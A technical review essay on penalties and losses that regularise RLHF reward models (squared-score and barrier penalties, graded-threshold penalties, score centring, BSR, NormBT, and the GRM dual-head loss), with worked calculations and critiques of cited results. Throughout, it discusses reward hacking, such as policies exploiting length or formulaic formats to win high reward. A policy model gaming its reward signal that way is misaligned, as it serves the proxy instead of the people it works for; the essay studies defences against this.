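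A penalty on the squared score r² corresponds to a Gaussian prior on r with mean zero. The negative log density of that Gaussian is r²/(2s²) plus a constant, where s is the standard deviation, so a coefficient c on r² corresponds to s = 1/√(2c). A larger coefficient means a narrower prior. *Safe RLHF* sets μ = 0.01, which in the one-pair calculation puts a coefficient of 0.005 on each squared score, because the penalty averages over the two answers. The prior therefore has a standard deviation of 10, which is very loose.

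Hou and colleagues state the term without a coefficient. At full weight, the standard deviation would be 0.71 and the best gap for a pair only 0.40, so raising the reward model's confidence about any pair above 60% would increase the loss. They presumably used a smaller weight. At a weight of 0.01, the best gap is 3.4, which is smaller than in *Safe RLHF* at the same nominal weight because Hou and colleagues sum the two squares.

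The scores may have been volatile because a constant shared by all of them drifted. The plain loss has no preferred level for the scores, and a penalty on their squares supplies one. The divergence on separable data is an unlikely cause, because the 32-billion-parameter reward model ranked only 68% of its training pairs correctly, and the 6-billion-parameter one 64%. With so many pairs ranked wrongly, multiplying all the scores would soon raise the loss, since each of these pairs adds roughly the gap between its two scores. This explanation is a guess, however, and the accuracies come from models that presumably already had the penalty.

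The penalty also doesn't fully match a Gaussian prior, because a prior on an answer's score should count once, however many comparisons the answer appears in, while the penalty counts once per comparison. This hardly matters in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, where annotators compared two answers at a time. In *Safe RLHF*, each prompt had three to six answers, so one answer could appear in up to five pairs. Suppose an answer beats opponents whose scores stay at zero, with a penalty of 0.005·r² per comparison. The score that minimises the loss is 3.4 after one win and still 3.4 after five, because the penalty grows in proportion to the number of wins. With a true prior, it would rise to 4.7 after five wins.

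That difference matters for overoptimisation because the ideal proxy in the proof by Aouad and colleagues pulls poorly supported answers towards the average more strongly than well-supported ones. A penalty that counts each answer once does something similar for answers in the training data, while a penalty per comparison loses much of the effect. Neither penalty acts directly on the answers a policy generates later, because those answers appear in no comparison.

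Hou and colleagues do not show the score distribution with and without the penalty. Their ablations cover the length of the policy's answers and reference rewards. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 65% accuracy on held-out pairs, three points below its training accuracy, but there is no unpenalised model to compare it with.

Their account of policy training suggests that the penalty left much of the problem unsolved. They write that scores differed widely between tasks and between prompts within a task. To correct for this, they generated one reference answer per prompt in advance and subtracted its score from that of every new answer to the same prompt.

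Subtracting a reference score shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, so it leaves the optimal policy under the KL penalty unchanged. In the ablation, however, it did affect PPO training. With the same hyperparameters, the reward improved similarly with and without the reference scores, but the estimated KL divergence rose much less without them. Using the reference scores also made the reward start near zero, which the team found made training more stable. An unhelpful zero point therefore mattered in this pipeline, and the team corrected it in the policy stage.

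### A barrier at plus and minus five

The developers of InternLM2, a family of open language models released in 2024, wanted something more practical. Different reward models produce scores on different scales, and each new one could force them to retune the settings of the PPO stage. They therefore added a logarithmic barrier to keep every score r between −5 and 5:

penalty = −log(r + 5) − log(5 − r)

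with a coefficient of 0.02, which they chose in preliminary experiments without giving the results.

The barrier becomes infinite at either limit. Its slope is 2r/(25 − r²), which after multiplying by the coefficient is 0.0017 at a score of 1, 0.018 at 4 and 0.2 at 4.9. The slope of a squared-score penalty grows steadily, and with μ = 0.01 it is 0.01, 0.04 and 0.049 at the same scores. The barrier therefore lets scores move almost freely in the middle of the range but resists them strongly near the limits. Unlike the squared penalty, it is undefined outside the range, where the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, so an implementation needs a safeguard in case an update carries a score past 5.

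In practice the scores may never come near the limits set by the barrier. With the Bradley-Terry loss and the barrier summed over both answers, the score gap that minimises the total loss for one pair is about 5.2, or scores of ±2.6. InternLM2 used a modified ranking loss that gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, which reduces this gap to about 2.8.

A fixed range also doesn't guarantee a fixed scale. One reward model could keep most of its scores between −1 and 1, and another could spread them from −4 to 4, and both would satisfy the barrier. With the same KL coefficient, the second model's scores would weigh about four times as much against the KL penalty. Normalising the scores after training, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, would set the standard deviation directly, but on its own it wouldn't rule out extreme scores, as the barrier does.

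The evidence for the barrier comes from the results of the whole pipeline. InternLM2's developers used neither advantage normalisation nor clipping of the value loss, two common stabilisers of PPO, and report that training remained remarkably stable, which they attribute partly to their scheme for collecting new preference data during training. When the policy found an exploitable error, they added 20 to 100 preference pairs showing that error to the reward model's data rather than relying on the barrier to prevent reward hacking, and report that this was enough to prevent it to a significant degree. Their ablation for the policy stage compares two ways of initialising PPO's value network, not reward models with and without the barrier.

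### Thresholds for graded preferences

The clearest demonstration of scores growing without a penalty comes from work on graded labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used comparisons in which annotators had also said how much better one answer was, on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their reward model learns six thresholds along with its scores. The thresholds divide the line of possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each level, and the probability of a level is

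P(level | Δ) = σ(upper threshold − Δ) − σ(lower threshold − Δ)

where the outermost intervals extend to infinity. The loss is minus the log of the probability of the annotator's label.

The scale is undetermined here too, now jointly for scores and thresholds. If a label corresponds to the interval from 1 to 3 and the model's gap is 2, the label's probability is 0.46 and the loss is 0.77. If all scores and thresholds double, the interval runs from 2 to 6, the gap is 4, and the loss drops to 0.27. At ten times the original scale, the loss is below 0.0001. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair has its gap in the right interval, multiplying scores and thresholds by any factor above one lowers the loss, which tends to zero as the factor grows.

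The theorem's condition requires the model to match the exact level the annotator chose for each pair, as well as rank the pair correctly. Pairs placed at the wrong level counteract the growth in scores. In the example, a gap of 4 under the same label has a loss of 1.5, which rises to 10 at ten times the scale. In a separate five-epoch run on the HelpSteer2 dataset, the model matched the exact level for 60% of training pairs, so the condition did not hold.

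To fix this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Because the gaps have to fit between the thresholds, keeping the thresholds small keeps most gaps small too, even though the loss doesn't penalise the scores themselves.

They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with the HelpSteer3 dataset, using thresholds symmetric around zero. At λ = 0, the thresholds grew throughout training, the outermost ones fastest, and the scores of preferred and rejected answers moved apart without levelling off. At λ = 0.1, the thresholds settled after a series of sudden jumps. At λ = 1, they settled within the first 100,000 steps. With either penalty, held-out scores stabilised at around 0 to 2 for preferred answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

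This is the only ablation of a size penalty among these projects, and it supports the claim about stability. However, the training ran for eight epochs, which is unusually long, and a reward model trained for a single epoch might never reach the point where the growth becomes a problem.

Afsharrad and colleagues also overstate the threshold penalty's effect when they say it guarantees a finite optimum, because the top interval has no upper limit. For a pair labelled "significantly better", the loss is log(1 + e^−(Δ − t)), where t is the highest threshold, and it keeps falling as Δ grows even if t stays fixed. A flexible enough network could therefore widen the gaps on the pairs with the strongest labels without limit. A penalty on the scores would prevent this. The threshold penalty also doesn't centre the scores, because the loss depends only on the gaps between them.

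The comparison of the three λ values covers thresholds and scores but not accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues also ran a wider search over 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They found that values from 0.1 to 5 worked best, depending on the model and the data, and describe optimisation as unstable below that range, but they don't give the accuracies behind this choice. They also left out checkpoints from periods when the thresholds were jumping, so even a moderate penalty didn't make every checkpoint usable. Weight decay on the reward model's own parameters didn't improve results.

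On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the model with learned thresholds made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model, and the average gap on a wrongly ranked pair fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same 87% fall without correcting any errors, so the fall alone doesn't support Afsharrad and colleagues' claim that the errors became much less severe. A fair comparison of severity would first divide each model's gaps by the spread of its scores. The drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, so it does show better ranking. It can't be credited to the penalty, though, because the two models also differ in their loss and in how much of the annotators' labels they use.

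### Smaller gaps and the KL penalty

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed argument for limiting the scores. The paper, which introduced a training method called IPO, argues that the KL penalty on the policy stays effective because the reward model is underfitted, meaning that the gaps between its scores are smaller than fully minimising the loss would require.

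If the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty prefers the first by odds of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the first answer's reward minus the second's and β is the weight of the penalty. If every label favours the first answer, the ideal gap under the Bradley-Terry loss is infinite, so the optimal policy never produces the second answer, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore loses its influence on exactly those pairs whose labels are unanimous, which is every pair when each has only one label. A finite gap restores that influence. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, so it can't rely on an underfitted reward model to keep the gap finite.

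One can object that a larger KL coefficient would have the same effect as the penalty, since the score gaps in any real run are finite. If so, the penalty only saves the developers a little tuning.

These calculations support the objection, at least for the coefficients in use. Dai and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in all three rounds. Leaving the cost model aside, a gap of 3.9 at that value gives odds of e^39, so the optimal policy would still practically never produce the second answer. A 98% preference at β = 0.1 would require a gap of 0.39. That would take a μ of about 2, and the reward model would then give the preferred answer only a 60% chance of winning. Raising β to 1 achieves the same 98% with μ = 0.01. A real PPO run stops far short of these optima, but the comparison shows that β matters much more than a penalty of this size.

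The penalty and a larger β are not fully interchangeable, however. Suppose training without a penalty has reached a gap of 10 on a unanimous pair and 1.10 on a disputed one. With a penalty of μ = 0.01, the optimal gaps are 3.9 and 1.07. A larger β that has the same effect on the first pair acts on the second as if its gap were 0.43, which weakens a moderate preference that the penalty would have preserved. The penalty can therefore, in principle, restrain overconfident scores selectively. The benefit is doubtful when each pair has only one label, because the loss is the same whether the choice was obvious or due to chance, and the best gap is 3.9 in both cases. The network would have to learn the difference from similar pairs with conflicting labels.

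Training policies at several values of β against reward models with and without the penalty could settle this with fairly little compute. Best-of-n sampling would be a simpler first test. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report such a comparison, and Afsharrad and colleagues trained no policies.

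## Penalties that centre the scores

A squared-score penalty acts on both the average of a pair's scores and the gap between them. A centring penalty acts only on the average, pulling it towards zero and leaving the gap to the Bradley-Terry loss. Researchers introduced it to solve a narrow problem with groups of reward models. Later users have given broader reasons for it, such as protection against reward hacking, but these reasons have much less support.

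### A shared zero for several reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models into one. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds, and the scores were combined using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. The Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if a constant is added to all of a member's scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if these constants differ between members, the median and the minimum become meaningless.

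Suppose three ensemble members have constants of 10, 0 and −10 for some prompt, and their scores otherwise differ by only a point or two. The minimum is then always the third member's score and the median is always the second's, so either rule uses only one model's score. The mean avoids this problem because the constants add the same shift to every answer's score. The mean minus the standard deviation behaves worst. If the first member's score for an answer rises by 1, the mean rises by 0.33 but the standard deviation rises by 0.41, so the ensemble's score for that answer falls.

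To prevent this, they penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each pair:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) + η · (r_w + r_l)²

where η is a small positive number. The equation in *Helping or Herding?* has the wrong sign. It adds the squared sum to the log-likelihood, which training is supposed to maximise. Adding a constant to both scores leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, so one could raise that objective without limit by moving the scores ever further from zero. The accompanying text says that the term pulls the sum towards zero, which requires subtracting it from the log-likelihood or, as above, adding it to a loss that training minimises.

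With the right sign, the term centres the scores of a training prompt's two answers on zero for every ensemble member. This makes the members' scores comparable, but the scores still don't measure absolute quality. Two excellent answers to one prompt may score 0.5 and −0.5, and so may two terrible answers to another. On a new prompt, the constant added to the scores depends on how each network generalises, so the members can again disagree about where zero lies.

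A model trained on ratings of single answers has no free constant in its scores, so they need no centring. Eisenstein and colleagues used such models for one of their three tasks, checking whether a summary is consistent with its source.

### Why centring leaves the gap alone

The split of a squared-score penalty into shift and scale can also be written as an identity in the two scores:

r_w² + r_l² = ½ · [(r_w + r_l)² + (r_w − r_l)²]

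Centring penalises the squared sum of two scores but not the squared gap between them. Scores of 102 and 101 have a squared sum of 41,209. Centring shifts them to 0.5 and −0.5, which reduces the squared sum to zero and leaves the gap at 1. But scores of 50 and −50 also have a squared sum of zero, so on separable data a centred reward model can keep widening its gaps indefinitely, just as an unpenalised one can.

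For a single pair, the two parts of the loss don't conflict, because the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal force, while the centring term pushes both in the same direction. The coefficient therefore affects how quickly the average reaches zero, but not its final value. At η = 0.01 and an average of 5, the centring term pushes each score with a force of 0.2, compared with 0.27 from the Bradley-Terry loss at a gap of 1.

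This clean separation breaks down when the same answer appears in several pairs. Suppose three answers should score 2, 0 and −2. Their average is zero, but the pair of the best two has a sum of 2 and the pair of the worst two a sum of −2, so the penalty isn't zero. If a dataset includes every pair from a ranking of K answers, the squared sums add up to

(K − 2) · Σr² + (Σr)²

where both sums run over the K answers. The first part is a squared-size penalty. It vanishes only for K = 2. Once the scores are centred, the term restrains their spread with (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the force of a penalty on r_w² + r_l² at the same coefficient. That is two thirds for rankings of four answers and seven eighths for rankings of nine, the range that InstructGPT's labellers produced. Anyone who applies the centring term to such data is also shrinking the gaps, perhaps without knowing it.

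Centring can also affect the ranking through shared weights. With a linear head u and no bias, centring a pair requires u·(h_w + h_l) = 0, which restricts the direction of u and therefore the order of other answers. A bias in the head can remove an offset common to all prompts, but not one that varies between prompts.

### From ensembles to reward hacking

The term reached many more developers through TRL, a widely used open library for training language models. TRL offers it as a setting called center_rewards_coefficient, which is off by default and has an example value of 0.01. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* credits the term to Eisenstein and colleagues but doesn't repeat the argument about ensembles. It says that a mean-zero output is preferable "in many scenarios", and that people often get one by subtracting the model's average score.

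Other libraries have adopted the option too, including EasyDeL, a training library built on Google's JAX framework. EasyDeL correctly adds the squared sum to the loss it minimises. Its *reward config* turns centring on by default with a coefficient of 0.1, ten times the value in TRL's example, so someone who switches to EasyDeL may add the penalty unintentionally.

The stated benefits have also grown. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) cites a more robust training signal, and unofficial TRL documentation claims that mean-zero rewards help counter reward hacking.

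A more modest reason for centring the scores is numerical stability in policy training. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a reward with a mean near zero for every prompt has good numerical properties and helps stabilise training across prompts. The paper obtains such a reward by adding a constant for each prompt at the policy stage, without a penalty in the reward model's loss. The reason is plausible and fits the experience of the ChatGLM team, whose policy training became more stable when they subtracted a reference score for each prompt.

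The pair-sum penalty acts on each training prompt separately, which is an advantage over subtracting the overall average after training, as was done for InstructGPT. How much of this advantage carries over to the prompts used in policy training has to be measured.

The claim that centring reduces reward hacking is harder to defend. A policy exploits a reward model when a bad answer outscores a better one, and adding the same constant to both scores does not change which is higher. Centring could help only indirectly, for example if it changes the ranking through the shared weights, or if the pipeline combines the reward with hand-set values such as a fixed penalty for bad formatting.

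Experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues give some reason to doubt that centring does much to prevent reward hacking. They trained their preference-based reward models with the centring term and still found reward hacking, even with ensembles. Policies optimised for summary quality wrote summaries that were too wordy, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. Pairs of reward models also agreed less on the ranking of five answers to the same prompt as policy training went on. Centring can't fix this disagreement, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change their ranking. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but testing for one would require comparing policies trained with and without the term.

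### Centring a whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, make a much stronger case for centring, with experiments to back it. They call their method batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, or BSR. For a batch of B pairs, the loss becomes

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · [(1/2B) · Σ (r_w + r_l)]²

The bracket contains the average of all 2B scores in the batch. The experiments used 128 pairs per batch, and λ was 0.001 in most of them.

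The argument for BSR begins with the hidden state h. A score is the product of the head's length, the length of h and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Hong and colleagues found that the head's length stayed near its initial value of 1 during training. They explain this by the size of the head's gradient, σ(−Δ) · ‖h_w − h_l‖, which stays small because the two answers' hidden states are close together early in training and σ(−Δ) is small later. Score gaps must therefore grow because the hidden states move apart. In measurements on two 3-billion-parameter models, the average distance between h_w and h_l rose, as did its variance. This is the reverse of the theorem by Razin and colleagues, in which the hidden states stay fixed and the head grows without bound.

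From this they conclude that a wide spread in the lengths of the hidden states is the main cause of overoptimisation. They borrow the idea from research on image classifiers, where growing outputs make a network overconfident. They use "overoptimisation" to mean that accuracy keeps rising on familiar data while it stalls or falls on unfamiliar prompts and answers, which most researchers would call overfitting. A test on fixed answers can't directly detect the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

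#### The four generalisation tests

Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which 17 language models answered the same prompts, four answers per prompt. They took two answers for each of 51,200 prompts as training pairs and had ArmoRM, an existing reward model, label them as the gold standard. They then tested on

- the two remaining answers to the training prompts,
- new prompts with answers from the same 17 models,
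- the training prompts with answers from four other models, and
- new prompts with answers from those four models.

The first test measures accuracy. The others measure Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. Each table entry gives the result with the plain loss, then with BSR.

| Reward model | Familiar prompts and sources, accuracy | New prompts, τ | New sources, τ | Both new, τ |
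|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.813 → 0.813 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.842 → 0.842 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.850 → 0.854 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

BSR did at least as well as the plain loss nearly everywhere. The gains were modest, but larger on unfamiliar data, as Hong and colleagues predicted. When both prompts and sources were new, the largest gain was from 0.587 to 0.611, which means that the reward model ordered about 80.5% of pairs correctly instead of 79.4%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was negligible. Switching to unfamiliar sources lowered accuracy by far more than BSR raised it.

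The same experiment included two other losses that centre each pair, although Hong and colleagues don't describe them that way. One divides the gap by √(r_w² + r_l²). By the identity above, the result is largest when r_w = −r_l, so this loss favours centred scores regardless of their scale. It performed worst in every test. The other adds −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), which for any given gap is smallest when the two scores average zero. It did worse than the plain loss on all four models. Both losses change more than the zero point, but the results make it unlikely that centring is valuable in itself.

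#### Can a constraint on the average reduce the spread?

BSR penalises the square of the batch's average score, so its gradient on each answer is proportional to that average and is the same for every answer. If a batch has scores of 12, 0, −1 and −3, which average 2, BSR pushes all four down equally, including the −3, which moves further from zero. Hong and colleagues say that BSR penalises outliers because its gradient on each answer is proportional to that answer's own score. The gradient they print is that of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which *Safe RLHF* uses and which does restrain outliers.

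One can work out exactly how much BSR limits the spread. Write m for the midpoint of a pair's two scores. The batch average is the average of the midpoints, so the gaps cancel out. If the midpoints have mean M and variance V, and the pairs in a batch are independent, the expected penalty is

λ · (M² + V/B)

BSR has no direct effect on the gaps and only a tiny effect on the differences between prompts. With λ = 0.001 and B = 128, the coefficient on V is about 0.000008. A pair with scores of 100 and 99 and another with −99 and −100 cancel completely. In a batch of one pair, BSR is the same as the pair-sum penalty with a coefficient of λ/4. As the batch grows, it becomes more like subtracting a single constant.

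Yet Hong and colleagues found that the lengths of the hidden states varied much less with BSR on all four test sets. Centring the scores may explain this. If the head has length 1, the score is the component of h that lies along the head. Suppose two answers score 12 and 8, and the rest of h has length 10 for both. Their hidden states have lengths of 15.6 and 12.8. Subtracting 10 from both scores gives 2 and −2, and both hidden states then have a length of 10.2. The scores still differ by 4, so the reward model's preference is as strong as before. A smaller spread of lengths can therefore be a by-product of centring, with no benefit for accuracy.

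This explanation works only if the plain model's scores are far from zero on average. Hong and colleagues remark that preferred answers get positive scores and rejected ones negative scores, which suggests that the average is near zero and BSR has little to correct. Even if a batch averaged 10, BSR's gradient on each score would be only about 4% of the Bradley-Terry gradient at a score gap of 1.

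Two explanations remain for the improvement in the tests. The push is weak but acts on every answer in the same direction, so it may add up over many steps and change what the shared weights learn. Alternatively, the training code may penalise individual squared scores, as the printed gradient implies. In that case the experiments are evidence about a size penalty, though a mild one, since at a coefficient of 0.001 the best gap for a single pair is still 5.8. An ablation comparing the squared batch average, the pair-sum penalty and the average squared score on the same data would show which explanation is right.

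#### RM-Bench

Hong and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on 80,000 public preference pairs from Skywork and tested them on RM-Bench, which compares answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles. The better answer is the plainer one in the hard category and the more elaborate one in the easy category. In the normal category, both answers have the same style.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
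|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues report a gain of more than 5% on complex tasks. Their table shows that as λ rises to 0.01, hard accuracy goes up by 7.9 points, but easy accuracy goes down by 6.5 and the overall figure stays at 70. The reward model seems to have become less biased towards elaborate answers, which helps when those answers are wrong and hurts when they are right. Accuracy fell slightly in the normal category, where style gives no clue, so the model did not get better at judging content.

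That trade may still be worth making. Hong and colleagues cite the benchmark's developers, who found that hard accuracy correlated most strongly with the quality of the resulting policy, while easy accuracy barely correlated with it.

The model in the first row is Skywork's own published checkpoint, so its training may have differed in other ways. Those differences probably don't explain the pattern, since the model with λ = 0.0001 scores almost the same and the shift appears across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained. They matter more for the finding about effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the hidden states occupy. Effective rank rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench for Skywork's checkpoint, but was about 33.5 on both with BSR. Hong and colleagues interpret the rise as overfitting. They give no figure for an unpenalised model that they trained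 themselves, so other differences in training could equally have caused the rise.

#### Policies trained with BSR

In a first experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy once against a plain reward model and once against one with BSR, using ArmoRM for the gold score. The gold score kept rising with BSR but levelled off in the second half of the run with the plain reward model. This is the most relevant evidence for a claim about overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues described a fall in the gold score, not a plateau. Both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so if the two reward models' scores were on different scales, the effective strength of the KL penalty also differed.

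A better zero point can't explain the difference, because Hong and colleagues trained the policy with RLOO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. They sampled two answers per prompt, so each reward counted only relative to the other, and any constant added to both cancels exactly. If BSR had an effect here, it must have changed the gaps between the rewards or the order of the answers.

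The last experiment trained a policy against the 8-billion-parameter reward models and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and adjusts the win rate for length.

| Policy | Average length in characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained against Skywork's checkpoint | 2,180 | 8.41% |
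| Trained against the BSR model, λ = 0.001 | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract describes this as answers 40% shorter with a 7% increase in win rate. The answers are 40% shorter than those of the policy before reinforcement learning, and 39% shorter than those of the other trained policy. The 7% is a relative increase, from 8.41% to 9.02%, or 0.61 percentage points. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts that is about five wins, too few to establish that one policy is better.

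The shorter answers are a much larger effect, and they fit the RM-Bench results, where BSR reduced the reward model's preference for elaborate text. A policy that matches another's win rate with answers 39% shorter has probably been exploiting length less. This is the best evidence that BSR reduces a known form of reward hacking. However, it comes from one pair of policies whose reward models had different origins, so the comparison needs repeating with a plain reward model trained in the same way as the BSR model.

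The one independent test of BSR's accuracy found no overall gain. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 pairs with and without BSR. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.23% with it and 72.25% without. With BSR, accuracy rose by about one point on safety, fell by about one point on reasoning, and did not change in the two chat categories. The result shows that BSR doesn't always improve accuracy, but it doesn't refute Hong and colleagues, who found that the benefit grows with model size, because the test used a single small model.

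### Rescaling updates instead of centring scores

Xie and colleagues start from the same gradient as Hong and colleagues but locate the fault elsewhere. For one pair, the size of the update to the head is

σ(−Δ) · ‖h_w − h_l‖

The first factor is the prediction error, which is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. The second is the distance between the hidden states, which does not depend on the error. Suppose a reward model scores the two answers equally in each of two pairs, so the first factor is 0.5 for both. If the hidden states are 10 apart in one pair and 1 apart in the other, the updates are 5 and 0.5. The first update is ten times as large, even though the model is equally wrong about both pairs.

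Close pairs often require care, such as two programs that differ in a single faulty line, whereas a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are far apart and easy to separate. On RewardBench, Xie and colleagues found that reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, they found that the gradient still grew with distance. This check is important because their formula is exact only for the head. For the rest of the network, they derive only an upper bound, under a smoothness assumption.

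Their method, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight

w = (running average distance) / ‖h_w − h_l‖

and treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, so the network can't lower its loss by moving hidden states apart. (A tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the average distance is 4, the two pairs above get weights of 0.4 and 4, and both updates become 2.

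NormBT adds no penalty, so it neither centres the scores nor limits their size. On separable data, the score gaps still have no finite optimum. NormBT instead changes the balance between pairs when the network can't satisfy them all equally well. This can change the ranking directly, rather than through a change in the zero point.

NormBT raised accuracy on RewardBench in all four of Xie and colleagues' main comparisons, which combined two base models with two datasets. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points, and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points. On RM-Bench, hard accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% and normal accuracy from 59.5% to 60.7%, while easy accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.8%. Unlike BSR, NormBT improved accuracy in the normal category, where style gives no clue. In best-of-n tests with up to 402 answers per prompt, NormBT also selected better answers than the plain loss,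 as scored by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model.

Its gains are sensitive to details, however. Replacing the running average with a fixed constant lowered the RewardBench average to 67.8%, below the plain loss's 72.3%. Measuring distance by cosine similarity gave 71.9%. Changing the smoothing value, which controls how quickly the running average updates, from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced the result from 73.6% to 72.5%, removing most of the advantage over the plain loss. This setting should matter little if the average distance changes slowly, so part of the variation may be noise between training runs.

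Label noise is a further concern because NormBT gives a large weight to pairs whose hidden states are close. The states can be close because one answer contains a subtle mistake, but also because the answers are equally good and the labeller had to guess. Xie and colleagues' argument applies to well-curated datasets, where close pairs usually have a clear winner, and is weaker for the noisy labels that many developers collect.

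The distance between the hidden states also matters for centring. The pair-sum penalty updates the head by 2η · |r_w + r_l| · ‖h_w + h_l‖, which depends on the sum of the hidden states and so doesn't shrink when the answers are alike. For example, if the hidden states each have a length of about 10 and are 1 apart, and the two scores are equal and add up to 4, then at η = 0.01 the centring update has a size of about 1.6 and the preference update 0.5. Until the scores are centred, such a pair changes the head more to centre the scores than to separate them.

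## Text-generation losses that preserve the hidden states

BSR and NormBT both respond to the geometry of the hidden states, meaning their lengths and the distances between them. Another group of methods is designed to preserve what the hidden states represent. A reward model starts as a language model, whose hidden states carry a great deal of information about text from pretraining on next-token prediction across a vast range of documents. Developers then attach a score head with random weights. The first updates pass through this head and can damage the pretrained features.

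With a linear head u, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the preferred answer's hidden state along u and the rejected answer's the opposite way, each with a force of σ(−Δ) times the length of u, where Δ is the score gap between the two answers. At the start of training, Δ is close to zero, so both pushes are about half as long as u, and u points in an arbitrary direction. The network can lower its loss by moving the hidden states along that direction instead of using the features that already separate good answers from bad ones. The head and the altered hidden states then fit each other on the training pairs, but the head can give misleading scores on unfamiliar text, whose hidden states the updates may have moved differently or hardly at all.

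Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues demonstrated this distortion in 2022, in theory and on computer vision tasks. One remedy is to keep training the network to generate text while it learns to score. Researchers had combined these two losses before anyone applied the distortion argument to reward models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained verifiers both to judge whether a solution is correct and to model language. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds an imitation loss on the preferred answers to the reward model's loss.

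### Two heads on the same hidden states

Yang, Ding and colleagues developed the idea furthest, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the language model's original output layer, the language head, and adds a reward head beside it. Both heads use the same hidden states, and the loss is

loss = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_reg

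where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss and L_reg depends on the language head's probabilities. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the language head gives to a whole answer y, and y_w and y_l for the preferred and rejected answers. There are three versions of L_reg:

- SFT, short for supervised fine-tuning: −log σ(β · log π(y_w | x))
- DPO: −log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])
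- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β · log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)])

By default α is 0.01 and β is 0.1, and π_ref is the base model before training. The SFT version trains the language head to imitate preferred answers. The DPO version is the direct preference optimization loss of Rafailov and colleagues, so it uses the preference labels a second time. Leaving out the reference model saves memory.

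The log-sigmoid in the SFT version has almost no effect. Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −200. The loss is then 20.0 and its slope with respect to the log-probability is −0.1, the same as for a plain imitation loss multiplied by β. The SFT version is therefore ordinary imitation with a weight of αβ, or 0.001. This agrees with an experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which the plain log-probability with α = 0.001 worked about as well as the default, while α = 0.005 did worse on every test. Even with this small weight, the term adds 0.2 to the loss in this example, compared with 0.69 for the Bradley-Terry loss of a model that scores both answers equally.

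The two heads learn from different positions in the text. The language head predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous token. The reward head uses the last hidden state, which the language head doesn't train on because no token follows it. The text-generation loss can therefore affect that state only through the weights that all positions share.

### From an adversarial policy to the language head

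Yang and colleagues derive their extra loss from a contest between the reward model and a policy that tries to exploit it:

minimise over θ: L_reward(θ) + γ · max over π of { average score r_θ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

where θ stands for the reward model's weights and γ is a coefficient. The maximum is the best result that any policy could achieve against the reward model under a KL penalty. A reward model trained on this objective pays for every high score that a policy could reach, including scores on answers that appear in no preference pair. Earlier work had used the same adversarial objective to improve DPO.

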